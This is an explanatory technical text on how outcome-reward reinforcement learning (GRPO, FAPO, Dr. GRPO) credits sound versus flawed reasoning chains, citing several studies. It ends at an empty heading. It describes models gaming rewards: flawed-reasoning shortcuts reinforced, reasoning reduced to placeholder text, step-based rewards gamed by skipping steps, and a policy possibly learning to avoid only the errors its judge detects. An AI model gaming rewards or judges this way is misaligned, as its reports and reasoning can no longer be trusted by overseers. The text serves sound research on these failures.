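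In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the share of each kind of chain by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is its expected advantage and $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. If the success rates stay fixed, the shares of the three kinds are proportional to $0.30\,e^{0.90x}$, $0.10\,e^{0.95x}$ and $0.60\,e^{0.075x}$, where $x$ is the amount of training so far, measured as the sum of $\eta/\sigma$ over all updates.

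| Training $x$ | Sound | Shortcut | Other flawed | $\beta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 5.25 | 68.5% | 29.7% | 1.8% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The share of sound chains more than doubles at first, as the theorem predicts, because most flawed chains fail and training removes them. The shortcut makes up a growing share of the flawed chains that remain, so $\beta$ rises, reaching $\alpha$ at about $x = 5.25$. From then on, the theorem's assumption is false and every update makes sound chains rarer. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only the reward would not notice the reversal.

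Wen and colleagues expect the opposite trend, with $\alpha$ rising and $\beta$ falling as training removes spurious correlations and false knowledge, but this is not part of the proof. In the simple model $\beta$ can only rise, because training shifts the flawed chains towards whichever kind succeeds most often. $\beta$ could fall only if particular kinds of flawed chain became less successful on the prompt.

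How soon the reversal comes depends on the update rule. If the policy had one adjustable score for each kind of chain and followed the plain gradient, the gradient for each score would be the advantage multiplied by the current share, which is 0.30 for sound chains and 0.11 for the shortcut. Sound chains would then grow faster at first because they are more common, and the reversal would come much later. Updates to a real language model change parameters that all chains share, so neither rule describes them exactly.

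Training can also stop before it has removed the flawed chains. When sound and flawed chains both succeed almost every time, nearly every group contains only correct answers, so the mixture stays as it is. Wen and colleagues saw signs of this in their training run, where a model judge accepted the reasoning in a median of only about 70% of the correct answers to fully learned questions.

They also acknowledge that the Logic Prior may fail. A base model can have biases or false beliefs from pretraining, and answer rewards may reinforce them if they appear in chains that reach the right answer. They suspect this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, though switching languages does not in itself make an argument invalid.

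### Group size, whole chains and shared parameters

The theorem does not actually need large groups. Let $F$ be the average advantage of a correct rollout. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so a wrong rollout must average $-\mu F/(1-\mu)$. A chain that succeeds with probability $\alpha$ therefore has the expected advantage

$$\alpha F - (1-\alpha)\frac{\mu F}{1-\mu} = F\,\frac{\alpha-\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

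This is positive whenever $\alpha$ exceeds the average reward, for any group of two or more. With groups of five, the expected advantages in the original example shrink from +1.00 and −0.43 to +0.85 and −0.36, but keep their signs.

Small groups make individual updates more erratic. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantages for groups of five. A correct response gets +1.79 if it is the only correct one and +0.45 if it is one of four. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by four instead of five.) A flawed positive therefore gets the most credit when no other response in its group is correct. In the example with 30% sound chains, about 14% of groups of five contain at least one flawed positive and no correct answer with sound reasoning, so flawed chains get all the positive credit. With groups of sixteen, the size used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero,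 this happens in about 0.6% of groups.

A bigger simplification is to classify every chain as wholly sound or wholly flawed. A flawed chain may contain nine valid steps and one invalid one, and its negative expected advantage applies to all ten. The theorem therefore describes how often the policy writes fully sound chains, not whether a particular invalid step becomes more or less common.

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ also depend on how strict the definition of a flaw is. Counting small, usually harmless gaps as flaws raises $\beta$, because most solutions with such gaps still reach the right answer. The same policy could satisfy the Logic Prior under one definition and violate it under another.

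The theorem also treats each prompt separately, although one set of parameters produces the chains for all prompts. Sharing parameters can help, since a shortcut that fails on other prompts loses probability everywhere, but it can also do harm. For example, a model may habitually guess that a symmetric expression has its minimum where all the variables are equal. Suppose this assumption holds for 80% of the training problems, and that on those problems the guess succeeds 95% of the time and a full derivation succeeds 70% of the time. On the other 20%, the guess always fails and the derivation succeeds half the time.

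If a single parameter controls how often the model guesses across all problems, its update depends on the average difference between the two methods. The derivation scores 0.25 lower than guessing on 80% of the problems and 0.50 higher on 20%, so the average difference is −0.20 + 0.10 = −0.10. The plain policy gradient would therefore make guessing more common on every problem, including those where the derivation is much better and the theorem's assumption holds.

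A large model can learn to guess on some problems and derive answers on others, so researchers have to measure how far updates on one kind of problem affect how the model handles another. Wen and colleagues note that their theorem explains only optimisation on the training prompts and does not guarantee that sound reasoning carries over to new ones.

### Learning from totals instead of steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies how much more data a learner needs when it receives only the total reward for each attempt, not the reward for each step. The result concerns the reward that a policy earns, not the validity of its steps, so it does not imply that checking steps is unnecessary.

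In their setting an attempt has $H$ steps, and its total reward is the sum of the step rewards. The learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts with their totals. It fits a model that predicts step rewards, so that the predictions for each attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. It then uses the model to fill in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm designed for step rewards.

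Errors in the fitted model may cancel out. If it rates an early step 0.3 too high and a later one 0.3 too low, the total is still right. A new policy that takes the early step but not the later one would then look better than it is. The importance of this problem depends on how far the new policy departs from the recorded attempts.

Suppose that each attempt has 20 steps with two options at each, that the recorded policy chose between them at random, and that the new policy always takes the first option. The new policy's sequence of 20 choices was then about a million times less likely in the recorded data ($2^{20}$). At any single step, its choice was only half as likely. Researchers had generally assumed that learning from totals depends on the first comparison, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. Jia and colleagues prove that the second is enough:

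$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The left side is the error in a policy $\pi$'s predicted reward when the learner uses the fitted step rewards $\hat r$. On the right, $C$ is the largest step-level ratio (2 in the example), $N$ is the number of recorded attempts, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward models the learner chooses from. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ and leaves out a constant factor.

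The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same state. If many attempts reach a state, many different beginnings combine with many different endings. Errors in the beginnings cannot cancel errors in all of those endings unless both sets of errors hardly vary, so matching the totals limits the errors in both the beginnings and the endings.

Jia and colleagues therefore describe learning from total rewards as no harder than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps. Those factors can be large in practice. For a fixed error, the bound on the number of attempts grows with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps, although a learner may need fewer attempts than the bound suggests.

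Language models also fit the key condition poorly. When a model writes text token by token, the state is everything written so far, so two responses that begin with different words never reach the same state. The last state contains the whole response, so the step-level ratio in the example returns to about a million. Jia and colleagues note this when they discuss token-level training.

Their guarantee also covers only data collected in advance, whereas RLVR samples new rollouts as the policy changes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that collect their own data and finds a fundamental separation between step rewards and total rewards. Existing algorithms learn some problems efficiently from step rewards, but that guarantee does not extend to learning from total rewards.

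### The advantage function as a step reward

Jia and colleagues also study methods that turn outcome rewards into step rewards by sampling continuations. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward. In a language model, this advantage is how much a step changes the continuation value, and the continuations can come from a different policy than the one being trained.

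This follows from the identity in the discussion of uniform credit, $R - V_0 = \sum_t (V_t - V_{t-1})$. If a fixed reference policy defines the values $V_t$, a rollout's step rewards add up to its final reward minus the constant $V_0$. The policy that collects the most step reward therefore also gives the most correct answers.

Rewarding each step with the continuation value itself, instead of the change in it, can lead to a worse policy. Suppose a solver can choose between two routes, each with two steps. On the safe route, the chance of success is 2/3 after either step. On the hard route, the reference policy always makes a mistake at the second step, so the value after the first step is 0. A better policy could take the second step correctly and raise the value to 1.

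The values add up to 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 for the safe route and 0 + 1 = 1 for the hard one. Training would choose the safe route and lose a third of the achievable reward, because the sum counts the same chance of success twice. If the reference policy takes the safe route, the value at the start is 2/3. The changes in value then add up to 0 for the safe route and −2/3 + 1 = 1/3 for the hard one, which correctly ranks the hard route higher. Jia and colleagues prove that some problems have a loss of at least one third, and conclude that using continuation values as rewards, a common practice in language model training, is theoretically unsound.

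The advantage-based reward is correct in the sense that it maximises the rate of right answers, so it still favours lucky shortcuts such as striking out the sixes.

### Training a judge on verdicts alone

Outcome rewards can teach a model to recognise invalid steps when it judges solutions instead of writing them. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a problem and a solution divided into steps. The model reasoned about the solution, labelled each step as valid or invalid, and predicted whether the final answer was correct. It earned a reward of 1 if that prediction was right and 0 otherwise. The step labels did not affect the reward, but GRPO gave them the same advantage as the rest of the response.

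The idea is that a judge who checks the steps properly will predict the outcome more accurately. Fan and colleagues make this precise with information theory. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the judge's written reasoning, and $S$ what the model represents internally about the solution before it starts to reason. $H(D \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, that remains given $S$. $I(Z; Y \mid S)$ is the information that the reasoning adds about the step labels. They prove that

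$$I(Z; Y \mid S) \;\ge\; H(D \mid S) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, S),$$

where $P_e$ is the judge's error rate on outcomes and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability.

If the judge predicts outcomes accurately from $S$ and $Z$, then $Z$ must supply most of the information about the outcome that $S$ lacks. Fano's inequality, which links error rates to uncertainty, bounds the shortfall by $H_b(P_e)$. Some of this information may be about the outcome and not the steps, but that part is at most $H(D \mid Y, S)$, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even when we know which steps are valid.

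The bound thus requires that the outcome is hard to predict without reasoning, the judge predicts it well, and it depends largely on whether the steps are valid. Flawed positives weaken the last condition. In the original example, 30% of solutions have sound reasoning, and the success rate is 0.9 for those solutions and 0.2 for the rest. The outcome then has an uncertainty of 0.98 bits. If the labels reveal only whether the whole solution is sound, 0.65 bits remain once they are known. If $S$ also contains no useful information, the guaranteed amount is 0.33 bits minus $H_b(P_e)$, which is positive only if the judge gets fewer than about 6% of outcomes wrong.

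Even in the best case, the bound guarantees at most one bit of information about the steps, because the outcome has only two possible values. Identifying the first error among ten steps, or determining that there is none, can require about 3.5 bits. Reasoning that concluded only that "the answer is wrong" could satisfy the bound without locating the error.

The experiments provide stronger evidence that the judges learn to locate errors. Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on ProcessBench, the benchmark of expert-labelled solutions, from 63.8 to 77.7. The score combines how often a judge finds the first error with how often it accepts an error-free solution. A version of the model built for longer reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2. When Fan and colleagues had the Instruct model give its labels without writing out its reasoning first, the same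 training raised its score by only 0.7 points.

Two human experts also examined the trained Instruct model's judgements of 60 solutions. The model had correctly located the first error in 47 cases and had also explained it accurately in 38 of those.

Other results match the conditions in the bound. On tasks where a model acts as an agent and uses tools, average gains were 2.5 to 5.4 points, which Fan and colleagues attribute to a looser link between individual steps and final success. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect it learned a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without properly checking the steps.

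Training the Instruct model to solve problems did not have the same effect. Fan and colleagues trained it on a collection of mathematics problems with the usual reward for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.8% on the 2026 AIME but fell from 36.4% to 33.3% on another competition. Its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. The solver's and judge's rewards both depend on a single outcome, but only the judge had to predict whether someone else's solution would succeed. ProcessBench measures how well a model finds errors in other models' work, so this comparison doesn't show whether the solver's own reasoning became more or less sound.

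## Does reasoning become sounder during training?

Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts that sound solutions become more common during training, as long as sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Their paper also responds to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already write, without teaching them new ones.

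### Base models with many attempts

The evidence for this view comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses has the correct final answer. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. When k is in the hundreds, it shows the share of problems the model can solve at all, even if only rarely.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. Most of the trained versions were built from Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters or from Llama-3.1-8B, and trained on GSM8K and MATH with a reward for correctness alone. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but once k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models matched and then surpassed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which has many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its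 trained version at k = 128.

A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 20% of attempts and the second in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%, while the trained model's is 50%. Yue and colleagues concluded that training moves probability towards solutions that already earn rewards and away from rarer ones.

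A large k also makes a model more likely to reach a correct answer by luck. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, meaning those it answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts.

On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each had 25 such problems. The base model wrote at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them, and the trained model did so for 23. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had seven such problems. Yue and colleagues set one aside because skipped steps made it hard to judge, and found a valid chain for five of the other six. The trained model had six and wrote a valid chain for four.

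These checks suggest that luck explains only a few of the base models' rare successes. They cannot show which model has sound solutions to more problems overall, because they cover only problems that a model rarely solved, and the AIME counts are very small.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one response has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. Suppose a model writes $n$ responses to a problem, of which $c$ have the correct answer and $d$ also have sound reasoning. The two measures are then

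$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Each fraction is the chance that $k$ responses drawn at random from the $n$ include no success.

For mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is the same model after RLVR on about 17,000 problems with whole-number answers. DAPO is a published variant of GRPO. Like Yue and colleagues, they found that the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

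The trained model's advantage was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could write sound solutions if it had enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's free-form physics questions, which differ from the training problems. They also compared a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 with a version trained further with RLVR. In mathematics, there was no clear gap between the two at large k, even on CoT-Pass@k.

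In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues said that RLVR improves CoT-Pass@k for all values of k, and called pass@k a flawed measure of reasoning. In the final version, they limit the claim about all k to the two AIME exams, which have 60 problems in total. They also accept pass@k as reliable for programming, where a program that passes all its tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

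The two groups also disagree about programming. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake trained ones there too, while Wen and colleagues found that one trained model kept its lead on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. A second trained model kept its lead on the only version for which they report its results. The groups tested different models, so differences in training may explain the disagreement.

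### The judge behind CoT-Pass@k

Wen and colleagues needed far more verdicts on reasoning than people could supply, so they used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It read each problem and solution, listed any errors or missing steps, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. It judged each solution three times. The researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

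The choice of rule matters because a large k magnifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer in 2% of its attempts, always by flawed reasoning, and the judge accepts one in ten of these flawed chains. Among 1,024 attempts, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 87%. If all three verdicts must be favourable and the judge's errors are independent, the chance falls to about 2%. In practice, a model that judges the same solution three times will often repeat its mistake, so requiring three favourable verdicts helps less than this.

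A judge that is too strict causes the opposite problem. If the base model writes only one sound solution in a thousand attempts and the judge rejects it for a missing step, the model gets no credit for that problem. To check for this, Wen and colleagues read solutions to problems where the base model had a small positive pass@k but a CoT-Pass@k of zero, and agreed with the judge that the solutions contained critical errors.

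In one of them, the problem is about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model wrote that the rhombus must be a square, which is false. It then placed the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

These checks support the judge's rejections of the base model's work, but they are less informative about whether the trained model's accepted solutions were sound. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their result could also mean that training produces more chains in which this particular judge finds no error.

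### Soundness during a training run

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and had the judge check solutions along the way. The share of single attempts on the 2024 AIME with both a correct answer and accepted reasoning (CoT-Pass@1) rose noticeably within the first 20 training steps. Among correct answers to the training problems, the average share with accepted reasoning rose slowly throughout the run, on both easy and hard problems.

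They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on chains that the policy had written at different stages of training. Copies trained on later chains answered more accurately, and the copy trained on the finished model's chains nearly matched that model's accuracy on AIME. This trend generally held even for chains in which the judge had found errors. Because the test measured the copies' final answers, it shows that the chains became more useful to imitate, but it doesn't show that flaws became rarer.

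Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a less encouraging result in *FAPO*. They first used Qwen3-32B to judge rollouts from three models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B) on the DAPO training problems. Between 20% and 40% of the correct rollouts were flawed positives. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed at around 30%.

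One example shows how little the reasoning may contribute to a correct answer. Alice chooses a set of positive integers, and Bob lists every set of positive integers whose largest element is in Alice's set. The task is to find the sum of Alice's numbers, given that Bob's list has 2,024 sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B miscounted the sets for each number, guessed that Alice had chosen 1 to 10, and found that its check failed. It still answered 55, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10. Alice's actual numbers are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which also add up to 55.

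### How sound and flawed solutions can both increase

Sound solutions can become much more common even if the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays constant. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while 30% of correct answers still have flawed reasoning, sound solutions rise from 28% to 49% of all answers.

| | Sound and correct | Flawed positive | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
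| Before training | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| After training | 49% | 21% | 30% |

Sound solutions rise from 28% to 49% of all attempts, so CoT-Pass@1 improves, as Wen and colleagues found. Flawed positives, which are correct answers with bad reasoning, also rise, from 12% to 21%. Both increases come from attempts that used to end in a wrong answer. The share of correct answers that have flawed reasoning stays at 30%.

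This arithmetic explains how sound solutions can increase in one study while the flawed share stays constant in the other. It does not explain why Wen and colleagues also saw a rise in the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. They trained a larger model and used a different judge, and either difference could be the reason.

The mix of problems may also matter. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved. As accuracy improves, a larger share of the correct answers comes from such problems. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones, accuracy rises from 70% to 95% and the flawed share of correct answers falls from 26% to 20%. On the hard ones, accuracy rises from 10% to 45% and the flawed share falls from 60% to 50%. Reasoning becomes sounder on both kinds of problem, yet the overall flawed share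 stays at about 30%. Tracking the flawed share separately for each problem would show whether this happened in the FAPO run.

### Penalising flawed positives

If flawed positives slow progress, removing their reward should improve the final model. Ding and colleagues first tested this in the simplest way, by having Qwen3-32B detect flawed positives during training and giving them the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose more slowly at first but ended higher than with the ordinary reward. They concluded that flawed positives are useful early on, when the model can rarely write a sound solution, and harmful later.

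Running a large judge on every rollout is slow, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller detector from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained it on solutions with correct answers from Llama and Qwen models. Qwen3-32B checked each solution three times for the first error, and the researchers kept only the solutions on which all three attempts agreed. The detector received +1 for correctly deciding whether a solution was flawed and −1 for a wrong decision. If it correctly called a solution flawed but marked the wrong step, its reward fell by the distance between that step and the true first error, divided by the number of steps. In a ten-step solution with its first error at step 4, naming step 7 would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.7. This discourages the detector from guessing "flawed" without finding the error.

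The detector was tested on solutions from ProcessBench that had correct final answers. Before training, it caught 97.9% of the flawed ones, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, because it also flagged trivial points such as unsimplified fractions. After training, it caught 91.4%, and 87.5% of its flags were right, so one flag in eight still penalises a sound solution. Its combined score was slightly higher than that of Qwen3-32B, the model that had labelled its training data.

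FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization) uses this detector to change the reward. A sound solution with a correct answer gets +1, a wrong answer gets −1, and a flawed positive gets $1-\lambda$, which is 0 at the default $\lambda = 1$. GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards as usual.

Let $s$, $f$ and $w$ be the shares of sound, flawed-positive and wrong rollouts in a group. The average reward is $s + (1-\lambda)f - w$. A flawed positive has a negative advantage when its own reward is below this average, which simplifies to

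$$\frac{s}{w} > \frac{2}{\lambda} - 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the right side is 1, so training discourages flawed positives on a problem once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. The table gives the advantages for different groups of eight rollouts.

| Sound / flawed / wrong rollouts | Sound, plain GRPO | Sound, FAPO | Flawed positive, plain GRPO | Flawed positive, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 / 6 | – | – | +1.73 | +1.73 |
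| 2 / 2 / 4 | +1.00 | +1.51 | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| 4 / 2 / 2 | +0.58 | +0.90 | +0.58 | −0.30 |
| 6 / 2 / 0 | 0 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

When a group contains only flawed positives and wrong answers, as in the first row, FAPO's penalty has no effect. The penalty narrows the gap in reward between the two, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels this, so the flawed positives get as much credit as under plain GRPO. If the model only ever gets a problem right by guessing, FAPO therefore reinforces the guess in full.

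The last row shows an advantage of FAPO over the ordinary reward. When every answer in a group is correct, plain GRPO provides no training signal, but FAPO can still favour the sound solutions.

Ding and colleagues also argue that once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one, FAPO updates correct rollouts more cautiously than plain GRPO does, because the standard deviation of the rewards is then larger. This overlooks that the penalty also lowers the group's average reward. In a group with six sound rollouts, one flawed positive and one wrong answer, a sound rollout gets an advantage of +0.54 under FAPO and +0.38 under plain GRPO.

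### Accuracy and flaws after FAPO

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty. The model trained with the penalty (FAPO) scored higher on all six benchmarks they report, including one for programming, although all the training problems were mathematical.

| Benchmark | Ordinary reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 |
| AMC | 85.0 | 91.6 |
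| MATH | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 51.0 | 53.1 |

With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the 2025 exam. On GPQA-Diamond, where a model can pick one of four options, it fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. Qwen3-32B had also labelled the detector's training data, so the policy may have learned to avoid the errors Qwen3-32B detects while still making those it misses.

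Human checks found a difference in the same direction, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. Ding and colleagues read 20 correct answers from each model on each of these three benchmarks and found flawed reasoning in 15 of the 60 answers from the model trained with the ordinary reward and 9 of the 60 from the FAPO model.

The default penalty was not the best one they tried. With the 7-billion-parameter model, performance was 32.1 without a penalty and 36.8 with $\lambda = 1$. A milder penalty, which takes effect only when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones two to one, gave 34.6. A harsher one, which takes effect when there are half as many sound solutions as wrong ones, gave 39.6. (By the formula above, these correspond to $\lambda = 2/3$ and $\lambda = 4/3$. The paper's table lists 1/3 and −1/3, which appear to be the rewards for a flawed positive.)

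The FAPO paper also tested a reward based on the share of steps before the first detected error. The model learned to write only the steps it had high confidence in and skip the rest, which produced the gaps in reasoning that the reward was supposed to prevent. FAPO's simpler penalty avoided this problem in the paper's experiments and added less than 20% to training time.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

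A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two ways.

Their first measure, causal importance, tests whether the model needs its chain of thought to reach its answer. The researchers cut the chain off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ of its original answer after $k$ tokens. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full chain of $T$ tokens:

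$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k, p_T\big).$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The distributions are over whether the model gives its original answer. If the probability of that answer is 95% before the reasoning starts and stays there, the score is 0. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the chain and 95% for the second half, the score is about 0.36 bits.

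The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Neither score measures whether the reasoning is valid. A chain that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes is invalid, but it could score well on both because the answer depends on that step and a reader could easily follow it. A valid chain could have no causal importance if the model already knew the answer.

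In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic checkers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer. Scores that started low rarely improved.

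On a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping a table of numbers, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate tables. In the most extreme example, Llama-3.2-3B learned to fill its reasoning on a number puzzle with "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

To test whether these models needed to reason, Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

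The soundness theorem may also not apply if the model settles on an answer before it begins to reason. Sound and flawed chains then reach the correct answer equally often, so the reward doesn't favour sound reasoning.

However, both measures rose reliably on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Outcome rewards seem to keep the reasoning relevant when the model needs it to solve the problem, which is consistent with the gains that Wen and colleagues found on AIME.

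### Restoring useful reasoning

Yu and colleagues tested two ways of raising the scores. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, and used reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini without its final answers. The approximate average scores after reinforcement learning were:

| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
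|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of them. The low scores without them were therefore partly due to the starting model, which rarely produced useful reasoning for the outcome reward to reinforce.

In the second method, which needed no worked solutions, Yu and colleagues added either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the outcome reward. Training on one score generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also tested a stricter version of the score that removes restatements of the question, and the gains remained. On tasks where the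 starting model almost never succeeded, the added rewards still led to more concrete steps but did not reliably improve accuracy.

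## How do length and difficulty corrections distort the credit?

GRPO rescales the uniform credit of the plain policy gradient by dividing each rollout's total by its number of tokens and the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Both divisions change how much each success or failure counts, but neither depends on whether the reasoning is valid.

### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. If a 1,000-token answer and a 4,000-token answer are both wrong and both have an advantage of −1, each token of the shorter answer gets −1/1,000, while each token of the longer one gets −1/4,000, a quarter as much.

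Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the effect of dividing by response length a length bias. It favours shorter responses when the answer is correct and longer ones when it is wrong. Suppose a response can no longer reach the correct answer after 1,000 tokens, and the policy can either stop or continue to 4,000. Both choices earn the same reward, so under the plain policy gradient their penalties cancel out on average. Dividing by length gives stopping the larger penalty per token, so the policy learns to keep writing.

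DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign of more advanced reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias from dividing by length may explain part of the growth. They also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses contained self-reflection more often than its base model's, but that this did not necessarily make the answers more accurate. Several popular open-source implementations of PPO also divide by length, although the PPO formula does not.

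Dividing by length also strengthens the training signal, whether positive or negative, for shortcuts that take fewer tokens than sound reasoning, although Liu and colleagues do not discuss this. In the earlier example, where a shortcut succeeds slightly more often than sound reasoning, the expected advantages were +1.10 for the shortcut and +1.00 for a sound chain. If the shortcut takes 500 tokens and the sound chain 2,000, each token of the shortcut gets more than four times as much credit. On problems where the shortcut usually fails, each of its tokens also gets a larger penalty.

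### Dividing by the standard deviation

When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on how many rollouts in the group are correct. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. The table compares these values with the advantages you get by subtracting only the mean.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Correct, with division | Wrong, with division | Correct, without | Wrong, without |
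|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

In a group of eight rollouts, a lone correct one gets 2.65 times as much credit as a correct rollout in an evenly split group. Part of the difference comes from subtracting the mean, because the lone rollout would still get 1.75 times as much without the division by the standard deviation. Lone failures are magnified in the same way, so if seven rollouts succeed and the eighth makes a mistake in its last line, every valid step before the mistake gets a credit of −2.65.

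Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions and only subtracts the mean.

### The objective behind each rule

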